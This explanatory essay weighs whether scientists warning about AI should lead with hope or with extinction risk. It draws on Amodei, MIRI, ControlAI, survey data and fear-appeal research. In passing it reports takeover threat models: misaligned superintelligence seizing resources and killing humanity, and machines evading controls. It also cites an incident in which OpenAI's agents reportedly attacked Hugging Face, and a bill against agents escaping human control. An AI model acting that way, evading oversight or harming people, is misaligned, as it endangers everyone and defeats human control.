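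People often use "existential hope" more loosely than Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who defined it as something a person could in principle calculate. For Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Ord's, it is an attitude towards the future. He told Conn it means that the future may be grander than we expect and hold opportunities we have never seen.

Whether the concept adds anything to the idea of existential risk depends on how good the future would be if humanity merely survived. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, and that survival would bring the best possible future, worth 100. The expected value is 90, and removing the danger adds the remaining 10. Now suppose survivors would probably waste most of their opportunities, so that survival is worth only 30 on average. The expected value is 27. Removing the danger adds just 3, while doubling the quality of the future adds 27. These numbers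 are invented, but they show why someone who fears a mediocre future might talk about more than survival.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a commenter objected that the paper's hopeful terminology could do harm where AI is concerned. The commenter thought people will have the most influence over the future when someone creates advanced AI, and that it would be better then for everyone to cooperate on a good enough result than to quarrel over whose personal eucatastrophe to bring about. Another participant agreed that what matters most is whether there is a long future, but worried that focusing on risks makes people attack each one directly, when they might do better to aim for a good intermediate state. The first commenter's point is strongest if advanced AI is coming soon, because there would be little time to reach such a state first.

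Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the term "existential hope", but they did not recommend hopeful language for every audience. In the same report, they said they thought "existential risk" was jargon and advised people to use the blunter "extinction risk" whenever that would do, because everyone understands it.

### Dario Amodei's reasons for and against

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that develops some of the most capable AI models and researches their dangers. In October 2024 he published a long essay about how well things could go with AI. It opens with four reasons he had mostly avoided the subject (Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*).

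Dario Amodei had focused on AI's risks mainly because he thought he could achieve more that way. He expected market forces to deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he said about them, whereas people's decisions can greatly change how likely the dangers are. He was also afraid of sounding like a propagandist, because AI companies that praise AI may seem to be distracting people from its drawbacks. He disliked the way some public figures talk about life after AGI, like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes the subject sound like science fiction, which puts most people off and makes the claims seem unreal.

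Amodei wrote about the benefits anyway, partly because people had concluded from his warnings that he was a "doomer". He had concentrated on the risks because he saw them as the only obstacle to a very good future. He also thought that a plan for dealing with emergencies was not enough, and that people needed something to fight for that would leave everyone better off and help them set aside their quarrels. He wrote that "fear is one kind of motivator" but that people also need hope.

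He tried to avoid his own objections by being specific. He described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, then asked what would still slow it down, such as the speed at which cells grow and the time clinical trials take. Even so, he thought discoveries on the scale of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, might come at least ten times faster. He also covered mental health, poverty, peace and the meaning of work. Tegmark's 2018 vision of life spreading through the cosmos would have been the kind of thing he wanted to leave out.

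The leverage argument is a serious problem for anyone who leads with benefits, including Tegmark and Amodei. If companies will build useful AI anyway, the public doesn't need persuading to want it. One possible answer is that the argument is about what people should work on rather than what they should say, and a hopeful message might bring more people to work on the risks. Another is that good outcomes may not be inevitable. FLI now argues that companies are racing towards the wrong kind of AI, and if so, describing the right kind could change what they build.

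The worry about propaganda applies more to Amodei than to Tegmark. Amodei's company earns money from AI, so readers have reason to discount his optimism, as he partly admits. Tegmark is a university professor who leads a nonprofit, and does not have the same product to sell.

Amodei's essay also doesn't quite use an opportunity frame, which would present safety as the way to reach the good future. He set out to describe what happens if everything goes right, and he mostly assumes that the AI is safe. When he mentions that AI with the wrong goals might ignore human laws, he remarks in brackets that this returns to the subject of risks. A reader can therefore finish the long section on biology without learning what anyone has to do to make the AI safe.

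In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page sequel that put the dangers first. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worried that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong, and doubted whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had said in 2024 that he would probably keep talking mostly about risks.

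### What organisations call themselves

An organisation can emphasise hope or danger in its name, which appears on everything it publishes. The Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024, were named after what they wanted to protect. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian nonprofit that supports university researchers, have names that refer to the danger.

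The phrases "future of life" and "future of humanity" are literally neutral, because a future can be terrible. They sound hopeful mainly because they suggest that there will be one. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes its mission as "preserving the future of life" and steering powerful technologies away from extreme risks and towards benefits. The page does not explain the institute's name, so any motive is an inference from this mission. The name suits an organisation that works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI, and that wants to discuss the good these technologies could do. Wanting a broad name would explain the choice as well as wanting to sound hopeful would.

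The names are a poor guide to what the organisations do. The Future of Humanity Institute was for years the best-known place to study how humanity might end. In his post announcing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the Cambridge centre, despite its name, could be seen as trying to increase existential hope. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both the Cambridge centre and FLI, so he evidently didn't think one kind of name suited every organisation.

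### From Singularity Institute to Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, worried that machines smarter than people would be dangerous unless someone worked out how to make them safe. In June 2012 it asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had started, to *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*.

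The request began with a story about a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading further, sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil is an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised the word as a name for ever faster technological progress. The institute instead meant an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It wondered how many clever people it had lost this way.

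The institute's original problem was that its name caused confusion, not that it sounded gloomy. But once readers began to suggest new names, they had to decide how strongly a name should suggest danger. The institute offered four candidates, including "The Center for AI Safety" and "A.I. Impacts Research". Several readers liked the first because it accurately described the institute's work. One thought "safety" sounded a little unsophisticated and preferred "risk reduction". Another argued against both "safety" and "friendliness", because they would make people who hadn't thought about the subject picture Hollywood films, and recommended a name that suggested advanced technical research and prestige.

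One reader proposed naming the institute "CRISIS", for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software", and praised the name's urgency. A critic replied that it sounded like something out of Hollywood and preferred a "bland but respectable" name. Another proposal was a broad name such as "The Center for Reducing Existential Risk", which would connect the institute with respected causes like climate change and make it look as though its interest in AI came from comparing many dangers.

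A few readers questioned whether the name mattered so much. One had seen a distinguished academic dismiss the institute because of its name, but another asked whether the academic would have dismissed it anyway after reading more, since many of its other claims were stranger than the word "singularity". The old name may also have helped by attracting clever people who were comfortable with weird ideas. These are good objections. A better name can keep people from dismissing the institute before they read its arguments, but they still have to find those arguments persuasive.

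The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, the month before, and had agreed as part of the deal to change its name to avoid confusion between the two.

MIRI chose its new name after doing market research. Researchers told the institute that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said that its name should be very general because an organisation's work can change. MIRI modelled the name on those of university departments and institutes, such as "Stanford AI Laboratory". It expected some supporters to worry that the new name didn't say in any detail what the institute did, but considered this an advantage because of the market research.

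This is better evidence than FLI's mission statement, because MIRI gave its reasons at the time. It supports the idea that an organisation recruiting researchers should avoid an alarming name. However, MIRI gave no figures for its research, and the researchers advised being neutral rather than hopeful. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one reader was glad that newcomers would no longer start with "weird initial associations".

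Despite its bland name, MIRI has a stark message. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two of the rejected names are almost the same as those of other organisations: AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, and the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. The readers who feared that "safety" would sound unserious could not have foreseen that hundreds of professors would sign that statement.

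### Governments drop "safety"

Governments also choose whether to emphasise danger or opportunity when they name meetings and agencies. In November 2023 Britain invited ministers, scientists and company leaders to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Later summits included the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Action" and "impact" can refer to good or bad things, so a host country can use them to invite people who care about growth, jobs or access to technology as well as people who fear disaster.

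In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Scientists who use an opportunity frame promise benefits to win support for safeguards, but a politician can repeat the promise and leave out the safeguards.

In the same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Only the American change can be described as a move from fear to hope. "Security" sounds at least as threatening as "safety", and the British government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Both bodies have continued to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

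### How people react to names and terms

These decisions rarely come with published evidence about how people react, though research on related words provides some. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which the term used for an automated decision-making system affected how members of the public rated it. A label can therefore change opinions of the same thing, although these labels were for a technology and not for an organisation or a danger.

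The closest tests come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published three pilot studies in November 2024. In one of them, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked movements devoted to various causes. Each cause had a moderate description and a more controversial one, and each person saw one of the two at random. For work on AI risk, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the more controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction.

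People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the difference varied a great deal by cause. It was large for factory farming, but there seemed to be none for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Such a warning therefore doesn't always make a cause less popular. Rethink Priorities did not single out work on AI as having either a large difference or none. Neither description of AI work promised any benefits, so the study compared a mild message with an alarming one and did not test a message about opportunity.

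A second study, with about 2,100 American adults, tested names more directly. One group saw only terms, another saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular even without a description. "Existential security", which means a lasting state in which the risk to humanity's existence is very low, did relatively poorly. This is evidence against the idea that positive words are more popular, because "security" names the goal and "catastrophic risk" names the threat. The least popular term was "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Most terms did worse without a description, largely because more people gave a neutral answer. They probably didn't know what the terms meant. In a forum discussion titled *Long termism vs existential risk*, a commenter reports that "global catastrophic risk" also did better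 than "existential risk" in earlier tests by Rethink Priorities.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults saw terms with descriptions. "AI safety" was one of the three terms they liked most, along with pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction, and one of the two they most wanted to learn more about. The British government took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute three months after Rethink Priorities published this, but public dislike of the word is unlikely to have been the reason.

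Rethink Priorities warned against relying too much on these results, because the samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences and different wording might have changed the results. The studies measured how much people liked a term in the abstract, and someone who likes "global catastrophic risk reduction" in a survey may not give money to an institute, take a job there or believe its warnings. The studies also did not include the names of any organisations. A fair test of FLI's name would show people the same mission statement under "Future of Life Institute" and under a name like "Institute for Extinction Risk", and measure who reads on, trusts the institute or applies to work there.

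Until someone does this, people who choose names will have to rely on intuitions that may not be very good. In *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, the Singularity Institute had earlier asked for help naming a new organisation to teach clear thinking. One reader warned the others that they didn't have typical minds and should try out names on the people they hoped to reach. Rethink Priorities later let its readers bet on six of its results on Manifold, a prediction market, and the favourite lost in four. Bettors expected the British public to like "effective altruism" more than "global catastrophic risk reduction", and "effective giving" more than "AI safety", but in both cases the public preferred the term about danger.

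## Why do other scientists lead with the danger?

Scientists who lead with the danger of AI usually rely on one or more of three arguments. The first is that honesty requires anyone who fears that AI could kill everybody to say so. The second is that a mild message cannot justify the drastic policies that some of them want. The third is that listeners respond better to plain conviction than to a softened message. An experiment could refute this last claim, but someone who believes that honesty requires a warning should still give one even if it persuades nobody.

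### Twenty-two words

The best-known warning of this kind is the one-sentence statement the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The 22-word statement leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it.

These omissions were deliberate. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details but shared a general concern. Hendrycks said that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". FLI's pause letter, published two months earlier, had made a specific demand and attracted few signatures from the leading AI companies. The heads of three of those companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind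 and Anthropic, signed the new statement, which did not commit them to slowing down.

More than 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell, Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and professors from Chinese universities also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta, where he worked.

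The organisers hoped to create "common knowledge", meaning that people share a concern and know that others share it. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank, but is less likely to do so after seeing a long list of eminent names. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only privately. He also argued for candour, saying in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

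But people who disagree can sign the same statement when it is so brief and general. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and was surprised by the headlines. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he does not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He had read the statement to mean that AI deserves about as much effort as pandemics and nuclear war, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The organisers' own headline probably added to the confusion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had only agreed that both should be priorities.

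Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected on different grounds, pointing out that the executives who signed were the people best placed to reduce the risk, and that the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen their own power. They also doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as a war or a pandemic already under way. The point about power is a good reason to be suspicious of the executives, but it doesn't apply to most of the professors who signed. Hendrycks said in the press release that the world must also deal with the harm AI is already doing.

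### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton had worked on neural networks for about half a century, and for most of that time he thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind in early 2023, partly because thousands of copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then pool everything they have learned, while people have to explain things to one another slowly, in words. He left Google that May so he could speak freely about the dangers.

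Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. He had known the arguments about uncontrollable AI for years, but has said he avoided them, partly because it is hard for scientists to accept that their life's work might do great harm. ChatGPT made the danger seem much closer, and he began to worry about the world his children and grandson would live in.

Both do more than warn. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would not work, because they would find ways around any controls. He suggested giving them something like "maternal instincts" instead, since the only example he could think of where a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was a mother and her baby. He admitted that he didn't know how to build this. He also expected AI to bring much better medicines.

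Bengio's hope is closer to an engineering plan. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm humanity. It is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely claims are to be true. Such a system could help with research, and it could block another AI's proposed action if it judged the action likely to cause harm. When he introduced LawZero, Bengio compared AI development to driving your family up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails. In early 2026 he told Fortune that the Scientist AI research had made him much more optimistic.

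Hinton and Bengio mention benefits like the cures and prosperity in Dario Amodei's essay, but the hope they mainly offer is a possible way to survive. A listener who hears about LawZero learns that someone is working on the problem and might succeed, which may prevent despair without making the danger sound smaller. Neither Hinton nor Bengio has tested whether it has this effect.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

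In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour improves, rather than writing the rules it follows, and they don't understand what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process cannot reliably give a system the goals its makers intended. They compare it to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. A superintelligence might similarly pursue something that has little to do with what its trainers rewarded. As in Tegmark's rhino example, it could wipe people out without hating them, by taking over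 the resources they live on, and nobody would be left to try again.

Many researchers reject the claim that unreliable goals make death almost certain, and the typical estimate of the risk in AI Impacts' surveys is far lower. But Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is why their institute, MIRI, now leads with the danger. By April 2024 it had made public communication and policy its top priority. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that researchers could make superintelligence safe in time, and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt its development.

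The next month Gretta Duleba, who ran MIRI's communications, set out how it would make this case. MIRI's objective, which it calls "Shut it Down", is to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Duleba wrote for policymakers first, then for their advisers and the general public. People had advised her to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme. She replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window.

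She gave three reasons. Many other organisations already used the diplomatic approach, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public, so there was room for a more direct approach. Audiences were also tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she thought only the whole message would motivate action as drastic as MIRI wanted.

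MIRI mentions a good future only in a footnote to its strategy, where it writes that never building machines smarter than people would be tragic and waste a great deal of potential. Tegmark opened his 2018 talk with much the same hope.

### Candour and proportion

The argument for candour is partly that listeners may notice when a speaker avoids their main concern. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares answers people who would rather he talked about job losses, terrorists with chatbots or data centres' water use. He replies that arguments a speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, for the same reasons the speaker considers them secondary, and that listeners will conclude the speaker is confused or hiding something.

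This is a good objection to anyone who campaigns on chatbots and children without caring about either. It is weaker against FLI's 2026 advertisements, because a person can sincerely worry about both children and extinction, and Tegmark discusses extinction openly elsewhere.

Candour also requires people who disagree about the risk to say different things. Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly say that everyone will die. Hinton cannot, because in late 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%, and he would mislead people if he left out that he thinks survival is more likely. Candour therefore gives scientists a reason to state the danger clearly, at whatever size they believe it to be, but it does not show that they must put the danger first or leave out the benefits.

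Soares made the argument from proportion, which is about policy, in a 2025 MIRI essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand tougher rules. He described the bill as more or less requiring companies to file annual safety reports, and wrote that it would be "fishy" for people to ask for so little if they really thought everyone was going to die.

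One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson and thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who attacked AI regulation as a burden on American innovation or a gift to large companies. To Soares, this showed that they had never understood the bill as an attempt to prevent extinction. He conceded that the episode was consistent with both views and couldn't settle the disagreement. He also understated the bill's strength. It would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down.

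The argument works for someone who wants to stop superintelligence worldwide, because governments would have to give up profits and perhaps military advantages, and no one would accept this to prevent deepfakes. It works less well for smaller requests, which don't need as much emphasis on danger. MIRI itself asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" in case they later decide to halt development, and FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration also asks for off-switches, without using the word "extinction".

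### Do people respond well to a blunt warning?

Soares also believes that the blunt message is more persuasive. He argues that people are good at reading social cues, so they will treat your fears as shameful if you seem ashamed of them, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if you speak as though it is obvious. He describes a dinner where others concerned about AI dared to suggest only that it might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that he feared a self-improving superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

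Soares also cites the advance praise for his book as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one said they had no time. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who doubts that AI will cause extinction but recommended taking the book's proposals seriously.

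Five out of seven is impressive, but the sample is tiny and the authors chose the people in it. Soares is open about the less flattering results. Few of the celebrities the authors emailed replied, most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and the table where the authors tried to record their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". No member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly.

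ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has kept better records. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she held with members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. Most of them knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. She explained the danger, then asked them to support a public statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". One in three of the lawmakers she met signed, although staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

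*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that the campaign had grown to 140 introductory briefings and more than 100 supporters by February 2026. It also reports debates in the House of Lords. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea) claims that ControlAI as a whole briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had over 110 British supporters.

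The signatures refute the prediction that no lawmaker would sign, but they are much weaker evidence that a blunt message beats a mild one. ControlAI didn't give other lawmakers a gentler briefing, so nobody knows whether a statement about fraud or job losses would have won the same one in three, or more. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting about AI risk, so they were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored the invitation. Dividing the 100 supporters by the 140 briefings doesn't give a success rate, because some supporters joined through colleagues or after constituents wrote to them. García Martínez thinks that deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress helped too.

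Self-reporting is also a problem because a campaign chooses what to count and when to publish, and it needs donors and staff to believe that the work succeeds. García Martínez handles part of this well. She warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks instead at whether they take a public stance, though much more has to happen before a public stance leads to a law.

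The briefings also differ from the approach Soares recommends. García Martínez advises against simply announcing that AI could cause extinction, because a lawmaker will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she shows lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's statement and lets them read the signatories' names. ControlAI's own statement begins with the danger, then praises specialised AI for advancing science, medicine and growth, and asks Britain to "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks" through binding regulation. Supporters may have responded to the experts, the benefits or the moderate request as much as to the word "extinction".

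### Warnings in September 2026

For a while, the public seemed to have lost interest in these warnings. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by observing that people had begun using AI for work and children's birthday parties and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Some American lawmakers were still discussing it: *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable on AI in April where the conversation turned to existential fears. The warnings returned to the news that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

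On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. In a public statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told readers not to underestimate AI systems, which he said would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power.

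Coxon's warning assigned blame, unlike the one-sentence 2023 statement, which the heads of both companies had been able to sign. The headline figure, a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was staying at Anthropic and said the company was trying its best. He and Coxon could both fear catastrophe and still disagree about whether their employer was behaving well.

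A week later Hinton spoke to members of Congress behind closed doors. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Sanders had also invited Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton's best-known remark came as he left. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," which Fourlis (2026) put in the headline of *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He was estimating the time left to set up safeguards, not predicting that superintelligence would arrive by then. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he said many researchers now expect superintelligence in only a few years. He called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl" and said, "We need to slow down."

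Those present responded strongly. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of the last few minutes in which people could still meaningfully control AI agents. Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species should be taken seriously, and that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. As with ControlAI's briefings, those who stayed away might have reacted very differently.

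### The fear of paralysing or alienating people

Critics of such warnings worry that people will give up because the problem seems too big for them to affect. García Martínez met this reaction when a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what to do about the danger, and complained of going home "very aware" but still not knowing. She then began to explain earlier in each meeting what a lawmaker could do next, without playing down the danger. She now advises other campaigners not to leave people "with just a huge problem". MIRI likewise asks its readers to talk to friends and family and to think about AI when they vote.

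This is a sensible reply, but it means accepting that a warning is not enough by itself. It also works better for lawmakers than for most of the public. A member of parliament can question a minister or speak in a debate, but an ordinary reader who is told that only a worldwide halt will save humanity can do little to bring one about.

The other worry is that talk of extinction makes scientists sound like cranks, and people stop listening to them. Duleba accepted that this might happen to MIRI for a time, and that some people might stop inviting it to meetings, but she expected its reputation for honesty to matter more in the end. Soares argues that softer alternatives have already been tried. He has watched people in Washington campaign for years about terrorists using chatbots, and sees no sign that this will stop anyone from building superintelligence. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism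 are mostly the wrong ones for that, and there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to stranger ones.

He grants that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. He objects to cowardice in what people say, not to politeness in how they say it, so a scientist could follow his advice while being friendly and admitting plenty of uncertainty.

Kennedy, at least, seems to have been neither paralysed nor alienated. He separately asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill to keep AI agents from escaping human control. The request needed unanimous consent, which his fellow Republican Rand Paul refused to give.

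## What has research on health and climate messages found about fear and hope?

Campaigners against smoking, drunk driving and skin cancer had to choose between fear and hope long before anyone campaigned about AI. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s and still disagree about them, and so do the organisations that might use them. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Much of the disagreement concerns a parliamentarian's complaint to ControlAI about going home "very aware" of a danger without knowing what to do about it.

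### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The best-known theory of how frightening messages work is the "extended parallel process model", which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why a more frightening message is often more persuasive, but not why it sometimes has the opposite effect. Witte intended the model to explain both.

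In this model, people who receive a warning make two judgements. They first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If they think the danger is trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials warned that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their homes had less radon than average.

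People who do feel threatened go on to judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy (would the action work?) and self-efficacy (can I carry it out?). If a sunbather who worries about skin cancer believes that sunscreen prevents it and that she can remember to put it on, she controls the danger by using sunscreen. But if she thinks it is too late for her, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid thinking about cancer, tell herself that doctors exaggerate, or resent them for trying to scare her, which may make her feel better but doesn't protect her skin.

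Threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their own fear. Witte thinks people weigh the two against each other, and she calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the "critical point". People who are confident in the remedy never reach it, however frightening the message, while people who see no remedy reach it immediately. People with moderate confidence respond better as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems too big for the remedy and they give up.

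Imagine a nurse who reads this warning:

> AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human, and no one knows how to control them. Many experts fear that these machines could kill everyone, perhaps within your lifetime.

She first judges the threat, which could hardly be more severe and affects her along with everyone else. She may still find it far-fetched and turn the page, much as most Americans ignored radon. If she believes it, she looks for something that would help but finds nothing in the text, so she relies on what she already thinks. If she thinks that governments never stand up to big technology companies, the threat outweighs her sense of efficacy. According to the model, she will then put the article away, decide that the experts are after attention, or get angry with whoever wrote it.

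Now suppose the warning continues:

> Parliament votes next month on a bill that would forbid companies to build such machines until independent inspectors confirm that people can switch them off. Your MP has not decided how to vote. You can write to her here.

The threat is the same, but the nurse can do something about it. Writing to an MP takes ten minutes, so her self-efficacy should be high. Response efficacy is harder to achieve, because she has to believe that letters can change an MP's vote, that the bill could pass, and that the off-switches would protect her even if companies in other countries don't have them. The new sentences help with the first of these beliefs, since an undecided MP might listen, but they don't address foreign companies. The model predicts that she will write the letter if she finds the bill convincing enough. Otherwise, the added text may make little difference.

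Nate Soares argued that it sounds insincere to warn of extinction and then ask for very little. Small requests may also fail because, according to Witte's model, a frightened reader won't be reassured by a remedy that seems too weak for the danger. A worldwide halt to superintelligence might be strong enough to remove the danger, but a reader may think it will never happen. Campaigners therefore need a remedy that seems both sufficient and achievable, which is much harder to find for AI than for sunburn.

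### The average effect of a frightening message

Researchers usually settle such questions with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In every experiment, one group received a message designed to frighten them, and a comparison group received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, such as what people thought of smoking, whether they planned to quit and whether they did.

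On average, the frightening messages worked, with an effect size of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If people rated their support for a law from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, an effect of 0.29 would be a difference of about half a point (0.29 × 1.7).

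With d = 0.29, and answers that follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the frightening message would have the higher score about 58% of the time. So fear appeals make a real difference across a large population, but you could not tell from one person's answers which message they had read.

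Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43 (about 67% in the terms used above), against 0.21 (about 58%) for those that did not. Messages that recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, also worked better than those that recommended a habit, such as regular exercise. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Those that also stressed that it could happen to the reader improved all three.

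Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not seem to help. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the difference between the moderate and highest levels was close to zero (d = −0.05), but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a loss of similar size. Mentioning death made no reliable difference either.

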